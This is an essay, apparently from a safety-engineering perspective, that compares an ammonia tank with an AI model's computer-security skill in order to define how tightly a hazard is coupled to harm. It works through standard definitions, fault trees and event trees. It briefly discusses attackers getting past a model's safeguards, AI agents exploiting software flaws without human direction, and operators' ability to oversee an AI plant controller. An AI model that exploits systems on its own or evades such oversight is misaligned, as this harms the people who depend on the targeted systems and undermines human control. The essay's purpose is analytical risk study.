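# Tightly and loosely coupled hazards: chemical spills, AI capabilities and the choice of a risk-assessment method

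## Hazard, harm and risk in safety engineering

Risk assessment identifies what could cause harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers developed its vocabulary for physical things such as machines, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. AI developers and regulators now apply that vocabulary to systems that are often dangerous because of the information they contain or the tasks they can perform. It fits awkwardly because some hazards can cause harm directly, while others do so only through a series of further events and other people's decisions.

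Suppose a tank of liquid ammonia stands beside a housing estate. Ammonia is toxic to breathe, and if the tank leaks, the liquid boils off into a cloud that the wind can carry into people's homes. Most people would say the hazard is the tank, or the ammonia in it. The harm is burned eyes and lungs and, at high enough doses, death. The ammonia harms residents only if the tank leaks, the wind blows the cloud towards them and they don't get out of its way in time.

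An AI model that is expert in computer security can read a program's code, find a flaw and write code that uses the flaw to break in. Many more things have to happen before the harm occurs, for example before a hospital loses its patient records and has to turn ambulances away. Someone has to want to attack a hospital, get hold of the model and get past any safeguards its developer built in, or the model, working with its own tools, has to take some of these steps itself. The hospital has to be running software with the flaw still unrepaired, and its backups have to fail too. The same expertise could just as easily be used to empty a bank account, or do no harm at all because the hospital's own staff used it to find the flaw first. It is also much less obvious whether the hazard is the model, its expertise, the flaw or the attacker.

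### The standard definitions

Many product-safety standards take their terms from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft standards. They confirmed it as current in July 2025. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and risk as the probability that the harm occurs, combined with its severity.

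ISO/IEC also say that the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event (any event that can cause harm) and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. These factors are easy to identify for the ammonia tank. The residents are exposed because they live there, the hazardous event is the leak, and people can limit the harm by shutting their windows or leaving. The factors are harder to identify for the AI model. Nearly everyone who depends on software is exposed. The hazardous event could be the model writing the attack, someone running it or the attack getting through, since each of these can cause harm. Limiting the harm is up to hospital technicians whom the model's developer has never met.

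Guide 51's list of harms also suits the tank better than it suits AI. A theft of patient records injures nobody directly and damages no physical property. Safety engineers have been widening the list for some time, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that they increasingly count some psychological harm. For AI, it makes sense to add damage to institutions, such as harm to a hospital's ability to function.

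A second vocabulary comes from the management of organisations. ISO 31073 (ISO, 2022) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. The final draft of that standard, *Risk management* (ISO, 2021), also defines a risk source as an element that "alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". A hazard can be a risk source, but so can many things that people would not usually call hazards.

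"Risk source" is in some ways the better term for expertise in computer security. The words "in combination" cover something that does no damage until other things join it, and allowing the effect to be good or bad covers the hospital's own staff. But the definition ties risk to objectives, and those are mainly the organisation's. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, set this family of definitions aside for AI because it mainly concerns risk to an organisation, whereas advanced AI also puts people outside the developer at risk. ISO does tie objectives to the needs of interested parties, so the families beside the tank are considered, but only through the company's aims. As a compromise, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take the order of the steps from ISO's management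 standards and give priority to Guide 51 for the content. That seems right where most of the people who get hurt are strangers to the assessors.

### Three questions about risk

Guide 51 gives risk two ingredients and leaves open how to combine them. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the answer that most engineers still start from. A risk analysis, they argued, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x. The risk is the whole set of them:

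R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick did not want anyone to reduce risk to probability times consequence. A one-in-ten chance of one death and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a thousand deaths are different situations, but both work out to 0.1 expected deaths. They instead order the scenarios from least to most damaging and, for each level of damage, add up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. In an invented example, the tank has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a leak that injures one worker, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that injures 20 residents and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a leak that injures 500. The yearly chance of at least one injury is then 0.01101, of at least 20 injuries 0.00101, and of 500 injuries 0.00001. These points form a staircase when plotted, and the smooth line through it is the risk curve.

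Kaplan and Garrick define hazard in two ways. Informally, a hazard "simply exists as a source". The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. They write this as risk = hazard / safeguards, to show that more safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes but never zero. In a footnote, they define the hazard more formally as the set of scenario and consequence pairs, {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}, that remains when the probabilities are removed from the triplets. The two definitions differ slightly, because the first treats a hazard as a thing and the second treats it as a list of ways that harm can happen. This difference hardly matters for the ammonia tank, since the list is short and anyone who knows the tank can write most of it down. It matters more for the AI model, where writing the list is most of the work of assessing the risk.

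The list of scenarios can also never be finished. Kaplan and Garrick responded to the complaint that every analysis therefore omits something by adding a category, "other", and asking what probability it deserves. They treated probability as a measure of confidence, so they could assign one even to an event that has never happened. A probability of 0.632, for example, means being as confident of an event as of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. The fact that nothing in the "other" category has occurred yet is always available as evidence, but its strength depends on how long people have been watching, so it is weak for an AI model released last month.

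*Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) raises the related objection that the triplet implies analysts can reliably list and quantify the consequences. It gives AI as a case where both the type and the size of the consequences are highly uncertain. This is a stronger reason to distrust the triplet's numbers than to stop asking its questions.

### A hazard as a state of the system

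STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), which models a system as a set of feedback control loops, uses a narrower definition of a hazard. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines hazards in terms of losses, which can include deaths, wrecked buildings, failed missions, damaged reputations and leaks of sensitive information. The stolen patient records therefore count as a loss. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of conditions in the surroundings.

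What counts as a hazard depends on the system boundary, which Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw around the parts that the designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear plant can control whether radioactive material gets out, but not the wind, and perhaps not the distance to the nearest city. So the release is the hazard, and the wind and the city are part of the surroundings. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas has been in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the gas away from everyone, because people would have breathed it if the wind had blown toward them.

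A hazard must also be a state worth preventing. Leveson and Thomas do not call an aircraft in flight a hazard, even though it could crash, because aircraft are meant to fly. By the same reasoning, ammonia becomes a hazard only when it is outside the tank, because a sound tank is meant to hold it. Chemical engineers may find this use of the word strange. In a list of process-safety terms at InformIT, a leak of 10 kilograms of ammonia per second that produces a toxic cloud is already an "incident".

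In the AI case, the attacker and the hospital are outside the system boundary, as the wind is in a chemical spill. Assuming the worst case is, if anything, easier to defend here than for the weather, because an attacker deliberately looks for it. If the developer sells the model to security teams, the model's expertise is its purpose, as flight is an aircraft's, so the hazard would have to be something like "the model gives a working attack to a person with no right to it". If the same developer found that the model could also design a nerve agent, which none of its customers needed, having that skill might itself count as a state to prevent.

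### Where the definitions part

The two cases look quite different under the three definitions.

| What counts as a hazard | Ammonia tank | AI model expert in computer security |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC: a potential source of harm | The ammonia, the tank or a corroded valve | The model, its expertise or the flaw in the hospital's software |
| Kaplan and Garrick: scenarios paired with their consequences | A short list of leaks and the injuries from each | A long, open list of attacks and accidents, with different victims in each |
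| Leveson and Thomas: a system state that leads to a loss in the worst case | Ammonia outside its containment | The model gives an attack to someone with no right to it, or enters a network without permission |

For the ammonia tank, the disagreement over what counts as the hazard is mostly about words. Whether an engineer lists "ammonia" or "release of ammonia", the next entry is a toxic cloud. For the AI model, the possible hazards are separated by several steps and several people, so an assessor who picks one also decides which steps to study.

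Guide 51's definition, the broadest of the three, does little to settle the choice. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a Johner Institute page on medical devices, gives the example of a bug that causes a program to display the wrong medication, which leads to the patient being harmed. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong medication are all potential sources of harm. One solution is to use "hazard" only for the last link before people are exposed. In the hospital example, the hazard would then be the hostile code on the hospital's server, and the AI model would be only one of its causes.

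Troxell and colleagues think some of this is unavoidable. They hold that hazards are real features of the world, so a corrosive liquid is dangerous whether or not anyone has analysed it, but that how to divide hazards is a matter of judgement. The same chemical store can be recorded as an explosion hazard, a threat to groundwater, a source of chronic exposure or the start of a chain of failures at neighbouring sites, and each description may be justified.

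### Terms for AI systems

Discussions of an AI model's "expertise" often conflate capabilities, knowledge domains, affordances and propensities. A *capability* is something a system can do, such as finding flaws in web servers, whether or not it ever does it. A *knowledge domain* is a field covered by the system's knowledge, such as biology or computer security, and a single domain can support many capabilities. An *affordance* is something the system's surroundings let it do. For example, a model with internet access and permission to run programs can act on a flaw that the same model could only describe if confined to a chat window. A *propensity* is what the system tends to do. For example, two equally skilled models may differ in how often they help with a break-in when asked.

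Writers on AI safety have used the word hazard for more than one of these. Touzet and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk and scores on capability tests as proxies for the hazard. In the worked example in Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the hazard is a model's behaviour, which is further along the chain and closer to the people affected than a capability is. The model produces text whose biases disproportionately harm or benefit some groups. Khlaaf assigns this hazard a severity of "critical" and a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

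Feakins and colleagues adopt Guide 51's definitions, then list a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a hazardous *event*. This is hard to reconcile with those definitions, and "hazard" would fit better, because a capability can go unused for years without anything happening. They do recognise a related difficulty when training gives a system a goal that its designers did not intend. They ask whether this flaw becomes a hazardous event only once it causes billions of dollars of damage or when someone could reasonably foresee deaths, and who decides.

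The *coupling* between a hazard and a harm is how directly, and through how many outside conditions and choices, the one leads to the other. It determines how much an assessor can learn about the risk by measuring the hazard. Someone who knows how much ammonia the tank holds and where the houses stand already knows a lot about what a leak would do. A model's score on a computer security test covers only the first of many steps between the hazard and the harm, which is why Touzet and colleagues call such scores inputs to a risk model and not its output. Yet in practice, such scores strongly influence safety decisions. Ziosi and colleagues observe that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. These thresholds show that harm is possible, but they often neglect who might attack and under what conditions, which makes it hard to justify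 any particular strength of safeguard. US aviation instead has a risk threshold, which limits the probability of a given severity of harm. Failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. An assessor who misjudges the coupling may read a high score as a sign of imminent disaster, or a year without incidents as proof that the capability is harmless.

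## What tight and loose coupling between hazard and harm mean

The phrase "tightly coupled hazard" has no recognised author and no standard definition. It seems natural to call ammonia leaking beside a housing estate tightly coupled to harm, and an AI model's skill at finding software flaws loosely coupled, but writers on AI risk use the words for other things. Touzet and colleagues describe risk modelling as a "tight coupling", meaning that analysts should build scenarios and estimate probabilities together. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call the technical and governance questions about AI tightly coupled because nobody can cleanly separate them.

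The idea of coupling between hazard and harm is easier to find in the literature than the phrase. Jackson and colleagues describe a distance between a hazard, such as a latent capability, and the economic or physical damage that may follow. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this distance as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The rungs are the resources they already have, such as skills, money, materials and access, and AI can add some of the missing ones. A model's explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone without centrifuges, but may be more useful to a state that has them.

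In both accounts, the distance between hazard and harm can grow or shrink, but neither gives a way to compare an AI model with a tank of ammonia. To compare them, an assessor has to break that distance into parts and estimate each one separately.

### Three parts of coupling

Hazard–harm coupling has three measurable parts:

1. p, the probability that harm follows once the hazard becomes active
2. n, the number of steps in between that depend on someone's choice
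3. m, the number of different harms the hazard can lead to

A hazard is tightly coupled if p is high and n and m are low, and loosely coupled if p is low and n and m are high.

The value of p depends on where the counting starts. The ammonia becomes active when it leaks, but the starting point is less obvious for a capability. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, split a simplified scenario into three factors, where the vertical bar means "given that":

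P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds flaws for its users 1,000 times, that 20 of those times the user is an attacker, and that 2 of the 20 attacks hurt someone. Then p is 2 in 20, or 0.1, if we count only misuses, and 2 in 1,000, or 0.002, if we count every use. Counting only misuses makes the capability look more like ammonia because it leaves out the decision to attack, which is the main difference between them. So it is better to treat a capability as active whenever someone uses it, for any purpose.

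The surroundings also affect p. An ammonia leak in an empty desert, for example, has a p close to zero. Disaster researchers distinguish the hazard from exposure (who and what is in its way) and vulnerability (how easily it hurts them), and *AI risk* (2024) applies this distinction to AI.

Physical obstacles belong in p too, because someone trying to make a virus may have taken every necessary decision and still fail at the laboratory work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed several stages of the work.

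A step counts towards n only if harm requires somebody to act and that person could realistically have done something else. An attacker's decision to break into a hospital counts, but the hospital's failure to repair its software requires nobody to act, so it belongs in p. If there are several routes to harm, n refers to the most likely one.

Counting choices is useful even though p already reflects how likely they are, because people adapt, whereas ammonia doesn't change course when residents shut their windows. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which attackers send fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or access. An attacker whose first 100 messages fail will design the 101st differently, so an analyst who treats each message as an independent trial with the same odds will underestimate the chance that one eventually works.

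Choices also require different evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) models AI-assisted cyberattacks using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each necessary tactic works and the damage from each successful attack. The first two depend on what people decide to do, so testing the AI model alone will not reveal them. Murray and colleagues intend the method to work for biological weapons and loss of control as well, but they do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption to the job market, which build up through knock-on effects over time. Those harms involve so many decisions by so many people that n is hardly countable.

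The value of m depends on how finely the assessor divides up the harms. Murray and colleagues measure cyber harm in US dollars, which turns theft, hospital closures and power cuts into a single kind of harm. By contrast, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four separate losses for one hazard, an AI agent that sends sensitive data to outsiders. A workable rule is to count two harms as different if preventing one would do little to prevent the other. Burned eyes and burned lungs from ammonia therefore count as one harm, because closing the windows helps to prevent both, while an emptied bank account and a power cut count as two.

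All three numbers change if the assessor names a different hazard in the same chain. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish hazards that arise close to the AI system, such as a bypass of security controls, from hazards just before the harm, such as an intrusion into the controls of a power grid. The intrusion is much more tightly coupled to a blackout than the hacking skill that made it possible is. Any loosely coupled hazard that leads to harm does so through a tightly coupled one. So it makes little sense to call a whole field such as computer security loosely coupled without specifying the hazard.

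### When the parts disagree

The three parts of coupling do not always go together, as these rough judgements show.

| Hazard becoming active | Probability of harm (p) | Choices needed (n) | Different harms (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia leaks beside houses | High | None | One: toxic injury |
| A dam bursts above a town | High | None | Several: drowning, ruined homes, loss of power and water |
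| Asbestos fibres escape during a day's building work | Low | None | One: lung disease, including cancer |
| A thief copies a bank card | High | One: using it | One: theft |
| An AI model finds a software flaw for a user | Low | Several | Many |

The ammonia is more tightly coupled than the AI model on every count. The dam and the bank card are harder to compare, because the dam needs no further choices but can do several kinds of damage, while the card needs a thief to use it but can lead only to theft. It is safest to call one hazard more tightly coupled than another only if it is at least as tight on all three counts and tighter on at least one. Otherwise, an assessor should say which count they mean.

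Adding the parts into a single score would require arbitrary weights, and the total would hide what the assessor needs to do next. Asbestos requires decades of health records, while the copied card requires a bank that can block it quickly.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, already keeps the parts separate, describing each risk along seven dimensions, including intent, linearity and order. Chin classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as intentional but also linear and first-order. A route to harm can therefore depend on a deliberate choice and still be fairly simple after that.

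How fast harm spreads is also separate from how tightly it is coupled to the hazard. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish direct pathways, where harm spreads rapidly, from systemic ones, such as misinformation that erodes trust in institutions. In their example of a direct pathway, someone exploits a security flaw and immediately compromises a system. This pathway is fast but still requires an attacker, so n is at least one.

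### Perrow's system coupling

"Coupling" was already a technical term in the study of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow used it in *Normal Accidents* (1984) to argue that some systems are bound to have serious accidents. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies his theory to AI.

Perrow classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are linear if people can easily see how one part affects another, and complex if the parts affect each other in sudden or unexpected ways. Coupling is tight if trouble in one part quickly reaches the others and leaves little time to step in. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of automated stock trading, which can go from seemingly normal to catastrophic before its operators realise anything is wrong. Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems that are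 both complex and tightly coupled.

One of Perrow's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The interactions were complex. For example, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion. The coupling was tight because trouble in the cooling system led within hours to a partial meltdown of the reactor core. But the containment building held in most of the radioactive material, and most later studies found no detectable effect on the health of people nearby. A fault in the cooling system was therefore only loosely coupled to injuries outside the plant, even though the plant's parts were tightly coupled to one another.

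The reverse is true of a lone drum of acid in a field. The acid burns anyone it splashes, but there are no other parts for a failure to spread to.

Tight system coupling can still raise p. If a fault spreads faster than operators can react, they will stop fewer leaks before anyone gets hurt. But Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable does not apply to hazard–harm coupling, which does not measure how often a hazard becomes active. Williams and Yampolskiy cite critics who reply that, even for Perrow's own systems, inevitability hardly matters in practice if the accident would take longer to happen than the system will be in operation.

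### Probability, dual use and information hazards

Harm can be unlikely even when hazard and harm are tightly coupled. Suppose a sealed steel drum of toxic liquid in a busy workshop has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking each year, and the chance that a leak hurts someone, p, is 0.8. The yearly chance of harm is then 0.00001 × 0.8 = 0.000008, or 8 in a million.

A loosely coupled hazard can be a greater risk than a tightly coupled one. Suppose people use an AI capability a million times a year and 1 use in 100,000 leads to harm. That is an average of ten harms a year. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one harm in the year is 1 − 0.99999^1,000,000, or more than 99.99 per cent.

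Coupling is also different from dual use. Something is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Many loosely coupled hazards are dual-use, including skill at finding software flaws. CSIS reports that AI systems in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. But tightly coupled hazards can be dual-use too. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and was used as a weapon in the First World War, and a leaking cylinder hurts people whatever its owner wanted it for. A detailed plan for attacking a particular building has no good use, but it is still loosely coupled to harm in at least one respect, because somebody has to decide to carry it out.

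The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of an information hazard comes closer to the idea. It means a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as a recipe for a nerve agent. Most of the alarming examples are loosely coupled, since a reader has to act on the information before it causes harm. But some are tightly coupled. For example, a woman who never wanted to know that she carries the gene for an incurable disease may suffer as soon as a relative tells her.

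A capability is also more than information, because an AI system may be able to carry out a task as well as describe it. Bostrom has a separate term for this, "artificial intelligence hazard". *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) quotes his definition, in which the threat comes "primarily from the cognitive sophistication of the program" and not from any equipment it controls at the start. The definition does not specify how many other people would have to act before anyone got hurt.

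### Four test cases

The first test case is a glass vial of a dangerous pathogen that breaks in a laboratory. A worker can breathe in the pathogen without anyone making a choice, and the main harm is a single disease. So n and m make the vial tightly coupled, even though p varies with the dose, the worker's mask and the worker's vaccination status. If someone instead steals the vial and opens it in a railway station, the same pathogen reaches people only after at least two choices.

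It is less clear where to stop counting the harms. If the pathogen does not spread between people, m is one. If it does, the broken vial could start an epidemic that closes schools and puts people out of work, partly because of decisions by governments and employers. The definition leaves open whether to attribute those harms to the vial. An assessor can set a limit, such as counting only illness, but this is a convention, and other assessors may choose a different one.

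A chemistry textbook is loosely coupled on all three counts. Nearly all its readers want to learn chemistry, so p is tiny. A reader who wants to hurt someone has to decide to make something, get the ingredients and then use the result. The result could be a poison, an explosive or an illegal drug, among other things.

Coupling does not show whether the textbook makes any difference. A poisoner may have learned the recipe from it, but could have found the same recipe in any library. CSIS recommends asking what additional risk an AI model creates compared with the tools people already have, and the same question applies to the book. The question is about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the help than without it. A value of p does not measure uplift, because it includes harms that would have happened anyway.

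The number of choices between hazard and harm, n, is largely enough to classify an unpatched software flaw. Most security flaws hurt nobody until someone obtains code that exploits them and decides to use it, so n is at least one. Khlaaf observes that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although "threat" is more specifically a security term. Here the flaw is a hazard and the attacker is a threat, and harm usually requires both.

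The number of harms depends on the program that contains the flaw. A flaw in an insulin pump might endanger only the people who wear one, while a flaw in popular server software could expose hospitals, banks and power companies. Touzet and colleagues explain that the standard severity score for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a flaw's intrinsic characteristics and largely leaves out how likely anyone is to exploit it in a given place. The score therefore does not measure how tightly the flaw is coupled to harm.

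It is also hard to say when a flaw becomes active. It exists from the moment a programmer writes it, but an attacker may discover it years later, and the software's maker may announce it together with a fix. The value of p, and possibly of n, depends on whether we count from the discovery, the announcement or the first attack. Some flaws can do damage without any attacker, for example by crashing a machine that a patient depends on, and on that route n is zero. Most flaws, though, are coupled to harm more loosely than the vial and more tightly than the textbook.

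The last test is an AI controller that opens and closes the valves of a chemical plant. If it opens the wrong valve, toxic gas can escape without anyone having to act. So n is zero, and m is small because it depends on what the plant contains. This makes the controller tightly coupled, even though it is an AI system.

The main reason is the controller's access, which matters more here than its capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a narrow capability can have serious consequences when it works through a powerful interface. If the controller only advised an operator, who decided whether to turn the valve, n would be one.

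Even with direct control, p depends on whether operators can step in. Williams and Yampolskiy list four things that affect this: the delay before the AI's output takes effect, how much of the plant's state is visible, how closely operators watch it and whether they can correct a problem once they see it.

The definition is hard to apply to a controller because it is unclear when the controller becomes active. If every command counts, p is tiny, because nearly all commands are correct, but p may be high if only wrong commands count. There may also be no single wrong command to count from. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a failure called "bursting", which engineers met in the 1970s and 1980s in controllers that adjusted their own settings. During long calm periods, these controllers received too little varied information to work out the right settings. The settings drifted, and the danger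 grew while everything looked normal, until the controller suddenly began to oscillate. It then became stable again.

It is also unclear whether the controller's own decisions should count towards n. Few people would say a thermostat chooses to turn on the heating, but it is more natural to say an advanced AI system chooses between plans. If its choices counted, the same accident would look more loosely coupled just because the controller was cleverer. It seems better to count only choices made outside the hazard, because each one gives someone else a chance to stop the harm. CSIS has a similar concern when it asks how many people AI removes from the workflow.

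Under this rule, an AI agent that finds and exploits a software flaw unaided, as some already have, can have an n of zero. Its m may still be very large, because m depends on every system the agent can reach.

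## The chemical spill as a tightly coupled hazard

An accidental ammonia leak goes through six stages: inventory, loss of containment, dispersion, exposure, dose and injury. Once the ammonia escapes, it can reach people without anyone making a further decision. Engineers can therefore work out the route from tank to lung before any accident, mostly from physics and old records. The likelihood of each stage is much harder to estimate.

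### From the tank to the injury

The *inventory* is how much ammonia the tank holds, and at what temperature and pressure. Operators know this from level gauges and delivery records. Ammonia boils at −33°C, so they store it either cold at roughly atmospheric pressure or warm under pressure. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a plant with one refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes and ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each. Cold ammonia spills into a pool and boils off, while pressurised ammonia bursts out as a mixture of vapour and droplets.

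For *loss of containment*, engineers need to know how often the ammonia escapes and how fast. The frequency usually comes from a failure-rate table. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes one that it uses when advising on building near hazardous sites. HSE's *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017) puts the chance of a major hole in a single-walled refrigerated tank at 1 in 10,000 a year, based largely on experience with tanks of ammonia and liquefied gas. The chance of the whole tank failing is 4 in 100,000 a year. A second wall that can hold the cold liquid cuts that to 5 in 10 million, but HSE relied on expert judgement to decide how much the second wall reduces the chance of failure.

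Even a large body of records can leave the failure rate uncertain. A survey of British liquefied petroleum gas tanks found no catastrophic failures in 280,000 tank-years, and HSE used it to derive a rate below 2.5 in a million per year. Assuming no failures up to 1992 lowered the figure to 0.94 in a million. HSE kept using 2 in a million, partly because 95 per cent of the surveyed tanks held less than a tonne and larger ones may fail at a different rate.

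How fast the ammonia escapes is a matter of physics. For liquid flowing through a hole, the release rate in kilograms per second is

release rate = C × A × √(2ρΔP)

where A is the area of the hole, ρ is the density of the liquid, ΔP is the pressure pushing it out and C is a discharge factor that allows for friction and turbulence at the hole. Under 20 metres of cold liquid ammonia, with C at 0.6, a hole 10 centimetres across releases about 64 kilograms a second. If someone closes a valve after one minute, just under 4 tonnes escape. After ten minutes, the figure is about 38 tonnes.

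*Dispersion* depends on the weather. Engineers take wind speeds and directions from weather stations and combine them with a stability class, which describes how strongly the air mixes. Lauridsen and colleagues had teams model a wind of 5 metres per second in neutral air and a wind of 2 metres per second in stable air, as on a calm night. The second case is usually worse because the cloud stays concentrated for longer. Ammonia gas is lighter than air, but a cold cloud full of droplets can be heavier and stay near the ground, so the analyst has to choose between models for light, neutral and heavy gases.

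*Exposure* depends on who is in the cloud and for how long. Census data show where people live, but a stadium may be empty most of the week and a holiday resort packed only in summer. Analysts often simplify this by calculating the risk to an imaginary person who stands outdoors at one spot all year.

The *dose* combines concentration with time, and toxicologists convert it into a chance of *injury* or death with a dose-response curve. The usual form is the probit function:

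Pr = a + b ln(Cⁿt)

Here C is the concentration in the air, t is the time spent breathing it, and a, b and n are constants for the substance, derived mostly from animal experiments. If n is 2, as analysts often assume for ammonia, doubling the concentration does as much damage as quadrupling the time. A Pr of 5 means half the people exposed would die, and a Pr of 4.75 means about 40 per cent would. French planners have used two fixed points instead of the whole curve. They take 6,200 parts per million for 30 minutes as enough to kill 1 per cent of people, and 1,000 parts per million for three minutes as the threshold for irreversible injury.

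### How engineers find the hazards

The first step is to list every dangerous substance on the site, with its quantity and location. This takes minutes for the ammonia tank. The list shows that something could go badly wrong but not how, so a team of engineers and operators usually follows it with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP).

In a HAZOP, the team takes one section of the plant at a time and states what it is supposed to do. They then combine a set of guidewords (no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of and other than) with flow, pressure, temperature and level, and ask of each combination whether it could happen, why, and what would stop it. For the refrigerated tank, some of the entries might look like this:

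| Guideword | What goes wrong | Possible cause | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Cooling stops, the ammonia warms and the pressure rises | Compressors lose power | A flare that burns off the vapour |
| More level | The tank overflows during a delivery | The level gauge reads low | A separate switch that stops the pump |
| Less pressure | The tank buckles inwards | A pump empties it too fast | A valve that lets gas in |
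| Reverse flow | Ammonia runs back towards the ship | The unloading arm breaks | A one-way valve |
| Other than | Something other than ammonia enters the tank | A mix-up at the terminal | Tests before unloading |

A HAZOP lists many possible failures but doesn't estimate how often they happen. To estimate those frequencies, engineers can draw a *fault tree*, which starts from one bad event and works backwards through its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together.

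Suppose the bad event is a break in the pipe that carries ammonia out of the tank, just beyond the shut-off valve. Mechanical failure, such as corrosion, could break it, and so could a vehicle or too much pressure inside. The pressure route needs two things to go wrong: someone traps liquid between two closed valves, where it expands as it warms, and the relief valve fails to open. With invented yearly frequencies, the tree gives

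0.00006 (mechanical) + 0.00003 (vehicle) + 0.001 × 0.01 (trapped liquid and failed relief valve) = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000 a year. This is a plausible size for a long pipe. Some of the teams that Lauridsen and colleagues studied assumed 1 break in 10 million per metre per year, which comes to 1 in 10,000 for a kilometre.

The multiplication is the easiest part to get wrong. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, stresses that the second probability must be conditional on the first event. If the same careless maintenance leaves the valves shut and blocks the relief valve, the relief valve might fail half the times it is needed instead of once in a hundred. The total is then 0.00059, almost six times as high, although the tank and the pipe are the same.

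An *event tree* runs in the other direction, from the break to its possible outcomes. A *bow-tie diagram* combines the two, with the fault tree on the left, the event tree on the right and the escape of ammonia as the knot in the middle. Engineers mark the safeguards on both sides. For this tank, inspections and crash barriers go on the left because they prevent the break. The shut-off valve and the public alarm go on the right because they help only after it.

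### An illustrative event tree

The pipe break has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose one person lives near the tank and never leaves home, the shut-off valve fails to isolate the leak one time in ten, the wind blows towards the houses a quarter of the time, and the cloud kills this person with probability 0.4 if it arrives. These last three probabilities are invented. In practice, the valve's failure rate would come from valve tests, the wind probability from weather records and the probability of death from the dose-response curve.

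| Outcome | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| The valve stops the leak | 0.0001 × 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| The valve fails, and the wind blows elsewhere | 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.75 | 0.0000075 |
| The valve fails, the cloud reaches the houses and the person survives | 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.6 | 0.0000015 |
| The valve fails, the cloud reaches the houses and the person dies | 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.4 | 0.000001 |

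The person's risk of death from this pipe is therefore 1 in a million a year. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the limit for members of the public at 1 in 10,000 a year, so this risk is a hundredth of the limit. It is also exactly at the boundary HSE suggests between risks that are "broadly acceptable" and those that are tolerable only if the operator keeps reducing them as far as is reasonably practicable.

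This doesn't yet show that the site is safe enough, because the tank can leak in other ways and the person's total risk is the sum over all of them. Ten similar scenarios would bring it to 1 in 100,000. HSE describes its figures as guidelines and has a separate one for disasters. For a case such as a chemical site next to a housing estate, it proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A large cloud from this pipe reaches the houses once in 400,000 years. If it caught 150 people and killed 60, the risk from this pipe would still be well below that limit.

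Once the pipe has broken, the chance that this one person dies is 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.01. This may seem low for a tightly coupled hazard because it covers only the worst injury to one particular person. If even a short leak stings somebody's eyes whenever the wind blows towards the estate, the probability of at least some injury is 0.25. The value of p depends on which harm it refers to, and to whom, so the assessor needs to specify both.

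### Threshold quantities

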